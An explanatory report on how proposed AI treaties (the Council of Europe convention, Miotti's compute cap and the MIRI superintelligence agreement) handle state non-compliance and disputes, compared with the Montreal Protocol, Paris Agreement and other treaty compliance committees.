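# Compliance procedures and ICJ dispute settlement in proposed AI treaties

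## The two ways a treaty responds when a state falls short

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out general rules for making, interpreting and ending treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whether they call it a convention, a protocol or a pact. A party is a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Some treaties also admit bodies such as the European Union. Treaties with many parties often set up a Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting where all the parties make decisions together.

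Many of these treaties provide two responses when a party fails to meet an obligation. One is a compliance procedure, the treaty's own process for examining and correcting the failure without a court. A small compliance committee usually runs it and advises the party concerned or the Conference. The other is dispute settlement, which treats the failure as a disagreement between states. They may resolve it by negotiation, mediation, arbitration or a judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court in The Hague.

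Villalobos and Maas found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new international AI institutions lack a detailed analysis of treaty design, which includes what should happen after a breach.

### One missing report

A hypothetical AI treaty requires each party to file a yearly report listing every large training run on its territory. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and the treaty counts a run as large if it uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. One party, State A, has filed nothing by the deadline.

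The simplest explanation is that State A cannot produce the report. Private companies do the training, so the government needs a law requiring them to disclose their runs, an office to collect the figures and engineers to check them. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) distinguished treaties that only restrain governments from treaties that require governments to regulate other people. Even a poor state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent is harder because the state must first build a system for regulating power stations and drivers.

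The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a close real parallel to the missing AI report. According to Chayes and Chayes, four years after its signature only about half of the member states had fully met their duty to report their annual consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), one group of these chemicals. An expert group recognised that the great majority of the non-reporting states were developing countries, most of which could not comply without technical assistance. Punishing such a state does not produce the data, because the state needs money, training and probably more time to report it.

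Alternatively, State A may have collected all the figures and concluded that it has nothing to report. Suppose a company used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ to refine it some months later. If this counts as a single run, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and State A must report it, but if it counts as two runs, neither reaches the threshold. If the treaty text does not mention refinement, both readings are reasonable, and technical assistance will not settle which is right. State A and its critics need an authoritative interpretation from the Conference of the Parties or a court.

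Chayes and Chayes regard this sort of ambiguity as normal in treaties, though their examples also show less innocent uses of it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed certain radars only on the periphery of each country. The Soviet Union placed some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably lawful. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this contributed to the Soviet decision to build another radar at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States also applied the treaty in ways that suited it. Under President Reagan, a Defense Department unit checked each test of space-based missile defence against classified rules, and usually cleared it because of design limits that outsiders could not necessarily observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted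 Soviet tests on those terms. A government that certified its own companies' AI training figures by its own unpublished method would be asking other parties for the same kind of trust.

The remaining possibility is that State A knows the run exceeded the threshold and is hiding it, perhaps because the model has a military use. Advice and interpretation would not help, because State A already knows how to report and does not dispute what the treaty means. The other parties would need verification, which is the collection and checking of evidence on whether a party is meeting its obligations. They might also need enforcement, which means penalizing a party to make it comply. A committee that can only advise cannot enforce the treaty, and a court may have no authority over State A. Either body may also lack the evidence to establish that the run took place.

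Verification matters even before anyone accuses State A of cheating, because incapacity, honest disagreement and concealment all look the same from outside. Treaties differ greatly in how they gather evidence. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, an example Dai gives, the treaty organisation carries out routine and special inspections. Other treaties rely heavily on states' own reports. Caroline Foster, in a chapter of Voigt and Foster's *General and Conceptual Issues* (2024), describes the International Health Regulations, which require states to maintain the capacity to detect and respond to disease outbreaks and to report on it every year. A state that reports late, incompletely or not at all faces no clear adverse consequence. Foster also cites an estimate that states' ratings of their own capacity are about 20 percent higher than those from joint evaluations with outside experts.

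How much enforcement a treaty needs depends partly on how often states break their obligations on purpose. Chayes and Chayes think deliberate violation is infrequent. They also think nobody can verify the general level of compliance empirically, and they treat states' tendency to comply as a plausible and useful background assumption.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but objected that states choose which treaties to make. States may comply without much enforcement because most treaties ask them to do little that they would not have done anyway, so a good compliance record does not show whether stronger enforcement is needed.

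They illustrated the argument with a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. The countries agree to cut their tariffs, and if one cheats, both tariffs go back up for a number of periods. The threat of two such periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent. As the cuts deepen, though, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty, and even the threat of permanent retaliation sustains a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the reasoning still seems relevant to AI, where obligations could vary widely in how much they require of states. A duty to report training runs is a small burden for a state that has nothing to hide, so assistance and clarification may do much to secure compliance. A ban on training above a certain size might require a state to give up a military or commercial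 lead, which would give it a much stronger incentive to cheat.

### What an injured state can do alone

No court has automatic authority over states, so the ICJ can decide a case against a state only if that state has consented to its jurisdiction, for example by accepting a clause in the treaty. Without that consent, the other parties are limited to what general international law allows them to do by themselves.

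One option is to suspend the treaty. Article 60 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention permits this after a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. One late report would hardly qualify, although years of hidden training runs might. In a treaty with many parties, the rules then depend on who is acting:

- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards State A or for everyone.
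- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and State A.
- Any other party may suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of all the rest. Disarmament treaties are the usual example.

The other option is a countermeasure. The International Law Commission (2001), the UN body that drafts general rules of international law, uses this term for a measure that would otherwise violate the injured state's own obligations. For instance, State B might withhold scientific data it owes State A under a separate agreement. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow countermeasures only to induce the other state to comply. State B may suspend its obligation only temporarily, and must as far as possible choose a measure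 that lets it resume performance later. Article 51 also requires the measure to be proportionate to the injury State B has suffered.

Both remedies suit a bargain between two states, where each performs because the other does, but they fit badly where every party owes the obligation to all the others. If State B answers State A's missing report by withholding its own, State A may not care, and the parties that did report now lack two sets of data instead of one. Under the ozone treaty, retaliating in kind would mean emitting more CFCs. United Nations records of the International Law Commission's debate while drafting the rule on breach include the argument that one state's breach should not entitle another to denounce a general multilateral treaty, since it would often be "unthinkable" to answer a breach by violating a general norm.

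It can also be hard to say which state has been injured. Fitzmaurice and Redgwell (2000), in *Environmental non-compliance procedures and international law*, cite the lawyer James Crawford's observation that the duty not to emit excess CFCs may have no primary obligee, meaning no state with the first claim to its performance. If the injury is spread across many states, a proportionate response by any one of them will be small, and each may prefer to leave the burden of retaliating to another. Article 54 of the 2001 articles preserves the right of states other than the injured one to take "lawful measures", but it does not settle whether these include countermeasures.

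Some AI obligations may not have this problem. If two rival powers agree to limit their military training runs, each will keep to the limit largely because the other does, so the threat to suspend the agreement would be a real deterrent. A duty to report training runs, meant to warn all states of dangerous systems, looks more like the ozone case. A single AI treaty could easily contain both kinds of obligation.

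### Collective procedures

From about 1990, treaty-makers added procedures that did not depend on one injured state confronting another. The parties to the Montreal Protocol finalised theirs in 1992, and *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* traces how compliance committees then became common in environmental treaties. Fitzmaurice and Redgwell saw the trend as evidence of a growing awareness that the rules on material breach and state responsibility could not fully deal with environmental obligations. A committee can take up a failure early and on behalf of all the parties. Foster points out that dispute settlement, by contrast, deals with disputes once they have crystallised and often focuses on past events.

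*The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures* suggests a less flattering explanation, which is that states may prefer a committee because they keep more control over the process and its result than they would before a court, and because its decisions are not final in the way a judgment is. Both explanations could easily be true of the same government.

A state that breaks an obligation still acts unlawfully when the breach is called by the softer term "non-compliance". Völkerrechtsblog's *In Between the Lines* notes that the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea used "breach" and "failure to comply" for the same conduct in its 2024 advisory opinion on climate change.

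In all the treaties that Fitzmaurice and Redgwell give as examples, the newer compliance procedure works alongside dispute settlement and does not replace it. The legal experts who advised on the Montreal procedure expected that it would only "to a certain degree" keep parties from taking breaches straight to confrontational dispute settlement.

An AI treaty on this pattern would give the other parties two ways to pursue State A's missing report. A committee could ask for the report and offer help in preparing it, but could not force State A to hand it over. The ICJ could give a binding judgment if State A had consented to its jurisdiction, but the Court has no police or army to enforce it. Anyone drafting such a treaty would have to consider what the two procedures can achieve together without the power to compel a state.

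## What AI treaties and drafts say about compliance and disputes

On 5 September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius. The treaty deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) contain its full text, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) comments on it article by article.

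Researchers and campaigners have drafted stricter treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban on AI systems that take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to develop. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building AI far smarter than humans with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised that draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and explained their choices in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

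| Text | Who may raise a concern | Who examines it | Time limits | What may follow | ICJ named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Any party to a dispute | The Conference of the Parties, if the disputing parties agree | None | Non-binding recommendations, or a settlement between the parties | No |
| Miotti | Any party to a dispute | The disputing parties themselves | None | Whatever they agree | No |
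| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft | Any party | An Executive Council of 15 states, by majority | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify | More monitoring, surrender of AI hardware, a call for sanctions, or a recommendation of "protective actions", which may include force | No |
| Scher and colleagues | Any party | An Executive Council of the United States and China, by consensus | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify | The same measures | Only in the commentary |

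### How far governments have gone

The Council of Europe convention is not yet in force. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl), listed 20 states and the European Union as signatories. Only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

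Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so the convention needs at least four more, including three from member states. Even if all of them had arrived in December 2026, the convention would enter into force only on 1 April 2027. The Conference of the Parties would then have until April 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure, and the founding parties until April 2029 to file their first reports.

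The United States signed on the opening day but has not ratified. China did not take part in the negotiations and has not signed. It could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if invited with the unanimous consent of the existing parties.

The MIRI agreement has even less support. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished the proposal under the same title in the proceedings of an AI safety conference, and still said that the political will for it did not exist. The 2025 version by Scher and colleagues sketches a gradual route as one possibility, not a recommendation. The route would begin with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese heads of state, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would also start tracking AI chips and research and share a limited part of what they found.

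### What would count as a breach

State A would not breach the Council of Europe convention by failing to submit its training report. It would owe the Conference a report on how it deals with AI activities by public authorities and private companies, but the convention does not require a list of training runs. The convention covers AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It leaves out national defence, does not require parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use.

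Parties also have considerable freedom in how they deal with companies. Under Article 3, a party may apply the convention's own principles to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its choice at any time. According to Overheid.nl, Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will rely on its AI Act, which already governs AI systems on its market. Two parties could therefore treat the same company quite differently without either breaking the convention. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right that undemanding treaties need little enforcement, the convention's weak procedures suit its obligations fairly well.

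The three drafts would require much more, and they state their main obligations as numbers. Scher and colleagues' agreement would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require each party to report any run above 10²² before it starts. State A's hypothetical run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would be 120 times the limit. State A's best excuse, that the original training and the later refinement were separate runs, would also fail because the agreement sets a lower limit of 10²³ for refinement, which it calls "post-training". State A's refinement used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, 400 times that limit.

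A numerical limit can also put a state in breach through no act of its own. Miotti's proposed treaty would require parties to prohibit even the possession of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations respectively. A government that joined the treaty might have to find and delete copies on its citizens' computers, and would be in much the same position as the states that could not collect their CFC data.

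Other obligations depend on judgement. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, but permit research on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. A new training method for a medical model might well fall into both categories. A division of the agreement's technical body would interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers and governments, and revise the categories as the field changed. State A could get an authoritative interpretation without going to court, but the officials who gave it could also change the rule.

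Further changes could come without State A's consent. The technical body's Director-General could alter the training limits at once if delay posed a security risk, and the change would last for thirty days unless the Executive Council extended it. The Council could also amend the agreement by consensus among its members, while other parties could only make recommendations. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft gave every party a chance to block an amendment to the main text, so the revision makes it much easier to hold a state to a rule it never accepted.

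### Procedures that depend on agreement

The Council of Europe convention has no compliance committee. Its Conference of the Parties, made up of all the parties, can identify problems, recommend interpretations and help settle disputes. The Council of Europe says the recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The Conference's role in a dispute is consultative, and both parties to the dispute must agree to involve it.

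A single party cannot compel the Conference to meet. The Secretary General convenes it when necessary, and must do so at the request of a majority of the parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. The Conference can restrict a state's participation in its work only after the Council of Europe has expelled the state, or broken off relations with it, over serious violations of the organisation's basic principles, so failing to carry out the AI convention is not enough by itself.

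Most supervision is national. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate a body to oversee its compliance, and this body must be independent and have enough powers, expertise and money. Under the explanatory report, it may sit within a government department as long as it keeps a sufficient distance from those it oversees. If one party's body did its job badly, another party could raise the matter with that party or at the Conference, but the convention gives no one the power to investigate.

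This could improve, because the Conference will decide the format of the parties' reports and how they are handled, and the explanatory report says that its rules must ensure effective follow-up. The Conference could perhaps use those powers to have a small group of experts review the reports and advise states that are struggling. A compliance procedure can be settled after a treaty is adopted, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol finalised theirs five years after its adoption.

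Miotti's compute-cap treaty leaves even more for later. Its parties would promise to negotiate an international agency to verify compliance and a protocol to let independent evaluators work inside their borders. They would report suspected dangerous AI projects to the UN Security Council and meet at least once a year in Geneva to review how the treaty was working. Until the agency existed, only the disputing parties would be responsible for settling whether a state had broken its obligations.

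### A concern under MIRI's Article XI

Scher and colleagues provide a much faster and more detailed procedure in Article XI of the MIRI agreement. If State B suspects State A of hiding a large training run, it notifies State A and shares its concern with the Director-General and the Executive Council. State B need not allege a breach, because the article also covers "ambiguous situations". State A must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days.

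Scher and colleagues modeled this step on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for a reply. They halved the period to five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long.

A rough calculation supports them. The agreement measures computing capacity in units of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform 989 trillion operations a second. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips, running at half that speed, would pass the 10²⁴ limit in less than six hours and could complete a run about 21 times the limit in five days. Inspectors should already be watching a data centre of that size, but if they were not, the run could be over before State A had to acknowledge the notice. A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that owners may keep outside monitored facilities, would need about four years to reach the same limit. Five days is therefore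 soon enough to address concerns about small hidden clusters or preparations for a larger run, but not a run already under way in a big data centre.

If State A's clarification does not resolve the issue, State B can ask the Executive Council to help adjudicate. The Council shares the relevant information it holds. It may also ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

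State B can also request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site it finds suspicious. If the Council approves, State A must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both states must approve the inspectors, and no party has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

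Article XI sets no deadline for the Council itself. A dispute could reach it within a week and then stay there for months.

If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrict State A's AI activities. It can also make State A give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take protective actions. Article XI does not match these measures to particular breaches, so State A could face any of them for either a late report or a secret superintelligence project. The same is true of mistreating a whistleblower, because Article X sends such cases to the same paragraph.

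The list contains no money, training or technical help for a state that cannot meet its obligations. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft invited voluntary contributions towards "capacity-building activities of member states", but the budget clause of the revised agreement omits this. The earlier draft also required a state that found a breach on its own territory to report the run, halt it, and get the agency's approval before resuming.

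The two versions differ most in who decides. In the earlier draft, the 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others elected by the parties. Each member has one vote and a majority decides, so the United States and China could both be outvoted. In the revision by Scher and colleagues, the Council starts with only those two countries and takes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. The revision does not define "proactive", but Article X expressly requires consensus for a challenge inspection. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own data centres, and probably a finding against itself.

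Scher and colleagues defend the smaller Council on the grounds that no AI agreement would be viable without both the United States and China. They add that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer states have to approve the changes. Both countries would receive everything the technical body learned, unfiltered, and would keep using their own intelligence services to check compliance. China could therefore conclude, without any decision by the Council, that the United States was cheating.

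Most other parties would lack that independence. They could raise concerns and might be invited to the Council's discussions, but they would have no vote and no right to see all of the technical body's information. The Council could order a small state to surrender its chips, but a dispute between the Council's two members could proceed under Article XI only as far as both agreed.

### Article XII and the use of force

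A party dissatisfied with the Council's response can act under Article XII. The article permits any party to take protective actions when it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. The target may be a state or another actor and need not have joined the agreement. Permitted actions include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of AI chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

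These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Normally a party would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, but it could skip them in an emergency or a "time-sensitive" situation. The Council may recommend protective actions, but a party does not have to wait for that recommendation or for any finding under Article XI.

A definition in Article II makes Article XII easier to invoke. If AI development exceeds the training limits without the technical body's authorisation, it is presumed to aim at creating superintelligence. State B would therefore not have to prove State A's intent. An unauthorised training run slightly above 10²⁴ operations would satisfy that part of the test, even if its developer only wanted a better customer-service model. State B would still have to show that bombing the data centre was necessary and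 proportionate.

The article also sets limits on the attack. The attacking state must publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or seek to change the regime, and it must end the action once the threat has gone. The other parties promise not to retaliate or to treat a proper protective action as aggression. Afterwards the Council reviews the action and can apply the measures in Article XI to a party that went too far. But if the attacker were the United States or China, it would again have a say in its own case.

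Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they could have left all this unwritten, as similar agreements often do. They spelled it out because they regard deterrence as essential and think it works better when states know what to expect. Written conditions may also make force harder to misuse. They hope Article XI is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before acting, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

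They cite as precedents UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspections. Only the sanctions were a Security Council decision. The others show that powerful states sometimes use force to stop weapons programmes, but not that the force was lawful.

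The legal basis of Article XII is doubtful. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, and states have long disagreed about how far self-defence allows them to strike first. Under Article 103, a state's Charter obligations also override its obligations under other treaties, so a group of states cannot agree to allow force that the Charter forbids. An attacker would have a better case against a party, which had accepted Article XII in advance, than against a non-party. A non-party would also not be bound by the promise not to retaliate.

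Article XII continues to apply to a state that leaves. A party that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. Under the Council of Europe convention, a party can leave on about three months' notice and has no further obligations.

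Scher and colleagues also consider the objection that their agreement is too lenient because it lets states keep their AI chips. A government that openly abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could respond. If states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, leaving far more time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the risk to preserve safe uses of existing AI, and rely on strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement. Their approach therefore depends heavily on Articles XI and XII, especially if the offender is one of the two countries on the Council.

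### No route to the Court

None of the four texts gives the ICJ jurisdiction over a dispute. Article 29 of the Council of Europe convention requires parties to seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice. Article XII of Miotti's compute-cap treaty has similar wording and refers to Article 33 of the UN Charter, which lists judicial settlement as a peaceful means. Two parties could therefore agree to take a dispute to the ICJ, but neither treaty would let one party take the other there without its consent. The Council of Europe says explicitly that the parties concerned must agree on any procedure.

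On disputes, Scher and colleagues mention the Court only in their commentary, where they note that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages parties to refer cases to it as appropriate. They borrowed the Convention's request for clarification, its Executive Council's role in settling disputes and its provision for sanctions, but Article XI of their draft has no equivalent of the reference to the Court. They do not explain the omission, though litigation would be hard to combine with a procedure measured in hours and days. They suggest that their Council could take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council too.

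The four texts also lack a facilitative committee, a small body that can advise and assist a party but not punish it. The Council of Europe's Conference can advise, but it is a meeting of all the parties and has no standing group to examine individual cases. MIRI's Executive Council is small and does examine individual cases, but it responds to violations with restrictions and penalties. Anyone who wanted both a facilitative committee and an ICJ clause in an AI treaty would have to borrow them from treaties in other fields, because these texts contain no model for either.

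## How an advisory compliance procedure works

The Montreal Protocol has had a compliance committee since the early 1990s. The Ozone Secretariat (2024), the treaty's permanent staff, explains in a primer for new members that the committee's written rules are only 16 paragraphs long, and that custom and precedent fill in much of what they leave out.

### From a reported figure to a decision

The current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), lets a case begin in three ways. A party can report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Another party can send the Secretariat a written concern with supporting evidence. The Secretariat can also raise a case when it notices a possible breach while compiling its report on the parties' data.

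The procedure takes months. When one party complains about another, the Secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the party concerned, which has three months to answer, or longer if the circumstances require it. If it hasn't answered after three months, the Secretariat sends a reminder. Within six months of the complaint, the Secretariat must pass the file to the Implementation Committee, with or without an answer. A complaint made in January might reach the Committee in July and the Meeting of the Parties, which is this treaty's Conference of the Parties, in November. By comparison, Article XI of the MIRI agreement would give State A five days to explain itself.

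In practice, most cases start with the annual figures that parties report. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025), the Committee took up five new cases of possible non-compliance that autumn. All five arose from the parties' own data rather than from a complaint by another party.

Zambia's case followed the ordinary course. In May 2025 it reported its 2024 consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that do not deplete the ozone layer but warm the climate. The total was 67 percent over the limit. The Secretariat asked for an explanation on 25 July. Zambia replied on 8 October that there had been a typing error and promised a formal correction, but it had not sent one when the three months ran out. On 31 October, the first day of the Committee's meeting, Zambia sent new figures that were still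 over the limit. The Committee drafted a decision, and the Meeting of the Parties adopted it the following week. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), the Parties urged Zambia to explain the excess by the end of March and warned of further measures. Zambia had supplied corrected data by July 2026.

Israel itself reported that it had consumed 4.33 tonnes of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), an older family of refrigerants that damages ozone, against a limit of 1.60. The treaty weights these tonnes by the harm each chemical does. Israel blamed the war, saying that its defence and health services had no feasible alternative, and promised a plan for returning to compliance. The admission probably did Israel little harm, since the Secretariat would have found the excess anyway in the data that came with it.

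The Committee consists of ten states. The Meeting of the Parties elects them for two years with geographical balance in mind, and each state picks its own representative. The Committee normally meets twice a year, tries to establish the facts and likely causes, and drafts a recommendation. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. A party under examination may take part in the discussion but may not help write the recommendation, even if it sits on the Committee.

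Under the text of the procedure, the other parties then have six weeks to study the Committee's report before they meet, but practice has departed from this. In 2025 the Committee finished on 1 November and the Meeting of the Parties opened on 3 November. Only the Meeting of the Parties can take a decision. The rule that keeps the party concerned out of the drafting does not apply there, so that party can argue against the result in front of the other parties.

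### Assistance, cautions and one suspension

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the measures the parties can choose from. Item A is assistance, which covers money, technology, training and help with collecting data. Item B is a caution. Item C is the suspension of specific rights under the treaty, such as the right to trade in the controlled chemicals or to draw on the treaty's funds. Suspension must follow the general law on suspending treaties, so the parties may not invent their own penalties.

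The parties did not use item C for more than three decades, until North Korea repeatedly exceeded its HCFC limits. In 2019 it consumed 72.27 tonnes against a limit of 70.2, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* records. It submitted a plan to return to compliance by 2023, then exceeded its 2021 targets by 0.01 tonnes of production and 0.03 tonnes of consumption. For 2023 it had promised to produce none and consume at most 33.2 tonnes, but it reported producing 24.77 tonnes and consuming 57.76.

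The Committee asked North Korea five times for an explanation and a revised plan, and the Meeting of the Parties cautioned it three times. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* (November 2025), the parties suspended all HCFC trade with North Korea until it returned to compliance. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) confirms that this was the first use of item C.

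The trade suspension addresses only part of the breach. The treaty counts consumption as production plus imports minus exports. North Korea consumed 51.43 tonnes in 2024 and produced 21.61, which implies net imports of about 30 tonnes. If every exporting country respects the suspension, consumption should drop far below the limit of 50.7 tonnes. But production was also about a fifth above its own limit, and a trade ban does not directly restrict production inside North Korea.

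It is also hard to say whether the parties were responding to defiance or incapacity. North Korea had said from the start that its plan depended on money and technical help from the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying. In 2025 its representative told the Committee that it was receiving no such help. The Fund had approved about $23.6 million for the country by 2020, so both accounts can be true only if support later stopped. Several Committee members objected to North Korea's silence. It had ignored repeated requests and had not even used the simple procedure for correcting its 2021 figures, which it had blamed on a calculation error.

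Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its 2024 limit on HFC consumption by 82 percent but was treated more gently than North Korea. It had cited a volcanic eruption and the rebuilding that followed, and had offered a plan. Many Committee members thought the plan was too slow because it would not bring the country back into compliance before 2034. The parties asked for a revised version and added a caution. North Korea had a much longer record of missed targets, but the difference in treatment suggests that a party's willingness to engage counts for at least as much as the size of its breach. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/10* supports this reading, as it calls for the Committee to consider a party's progress and the help it has had, even where there is a persistent pattern of non-compliance.

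### Government delegates or independent experts

Seats on the Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee belong to states, so the people who draft a recommendation are close to the governments that must later approve it. Iran and the United States both attended the meeting that sent the draft decision on North Korea to the Meeting of the Parties, which adopted all nine of the Committee's draft decisions that week.

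The drawback is that states have reason to fight over seats. At the same meeting, the Eastern European group of states failed to agree on a candidate for the Committee, and Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that only a regional group could nominate. Twenty-four states spoke in support of Czechia, and the argument continued past midnight without a result. Five of the ten seats stayed open until July 2026, when the parties held an extraordinary meeting to fill them. The Ozone Secretariat had warned that they might have to vote. The group eventually agreed on Azerbaijan, and the meeting lasted 50 minutes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026).

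The Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, has a committee of twelve experts who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Its rules are in the United Nations climate convention's (UNFCCC) *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*, which the parties adopted as decision 20/CMA.1 under Article 15 of the Agreement. Members need recognised competence in a scientific, technical, socioeconomic or legal field. Using independent experts should produce better-informed advice and fewer disputes between governments, but their independence is limited because the parties elect them by region and, if one resigns, that expert's government names the replacement. Experts may also find it harder than diplomats to judge what governments will accept.

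### Who can open a case

The Paris committee opens a case automatically when a party fails to submit certain documents, including its national climate plan and its mandatory reports, or does not take part in the collective review of progress. In these cases, the committee may not examine what the documents contain. If a party's reports show "significant and persistent inconsistencies" with the reporting rules, the committee can look into them only with that party's consent. A party can also refer itself to the committee, but it cannot refer another party.

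Under rules like these, a case would open automatically if State A failed to submit its training report. Other governments would not have to risk damaging relations by complaining, and the same rule would apply to all parties. However, a report that arrived on time but left out the largest training run would not open a case, so the trigger is more reliable at catching states that cannot complete the report than states that falsify it.

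The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 European treaty on the public's right to environmental information, participation and access to justice, has the most open of these procedures. Members of the public and campaign groups can complain directly to its committee, as can parties and the secretariat. This helps because governments often have little reason to report themselves and dislike reporting each other. But the committee hears most about countries where people know their rights and have organisations to help them, and these are not necessarily the worst offenders. A state can opt out of such complaints for up to four years after joining. *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures* counts Aarhus and Montreal among the "classical" procedures and Paris among the new ones, so the newer model is no bolder than the older one.

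The Minamata Convention, the 2013 treaty on mercury, falls between these. Article 15 sets up a fifteen-member committee, which can act on a party's submission about its own compliance, on national reports, or at the request of the Conference of the Parties. The Conference can therefore refer a problem to the committee that no single party wants to raise, if enough parties agree. Article 55 of the 2023 agreement on biodiversity in the high seas (the BBNJ agreement) also provides for a committee, but leaves the committee's working rules to that agreement's own Conference of the Parties.

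Leaving a committee's rules of procedure for later makes a treaty easier to conclude but can delay the start of the committee's work. The Paris decision called for the committee's rules by November 2020, but parties were still adopting rules at their 2022 session (UNFCCC 2023).

| Treaty | Committee | How a case can start | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 10 states | Self-report, another party or the secretariat | Assistance, cautions, suspension of treaty rights |
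| Paris Agreement | 12 experts | Self-report, automatically for missing documents, or with consent for persistent inconsistencies | Dialogue, help in finding support, an action plan, findings of fact |
| Aarhus Convention | 9 experts | Self-report, another party, the secretariat or the public | Advice, declarations of non-compliance, cautions, suspension of special rights |
| Minamata Convention | 15 members nominated by parties | Self-report, national reports or a request from the Conference | Recommendations |
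| BBNJ agreement | Members nominated by parties | Left to the Conference | Reports and recommendations |

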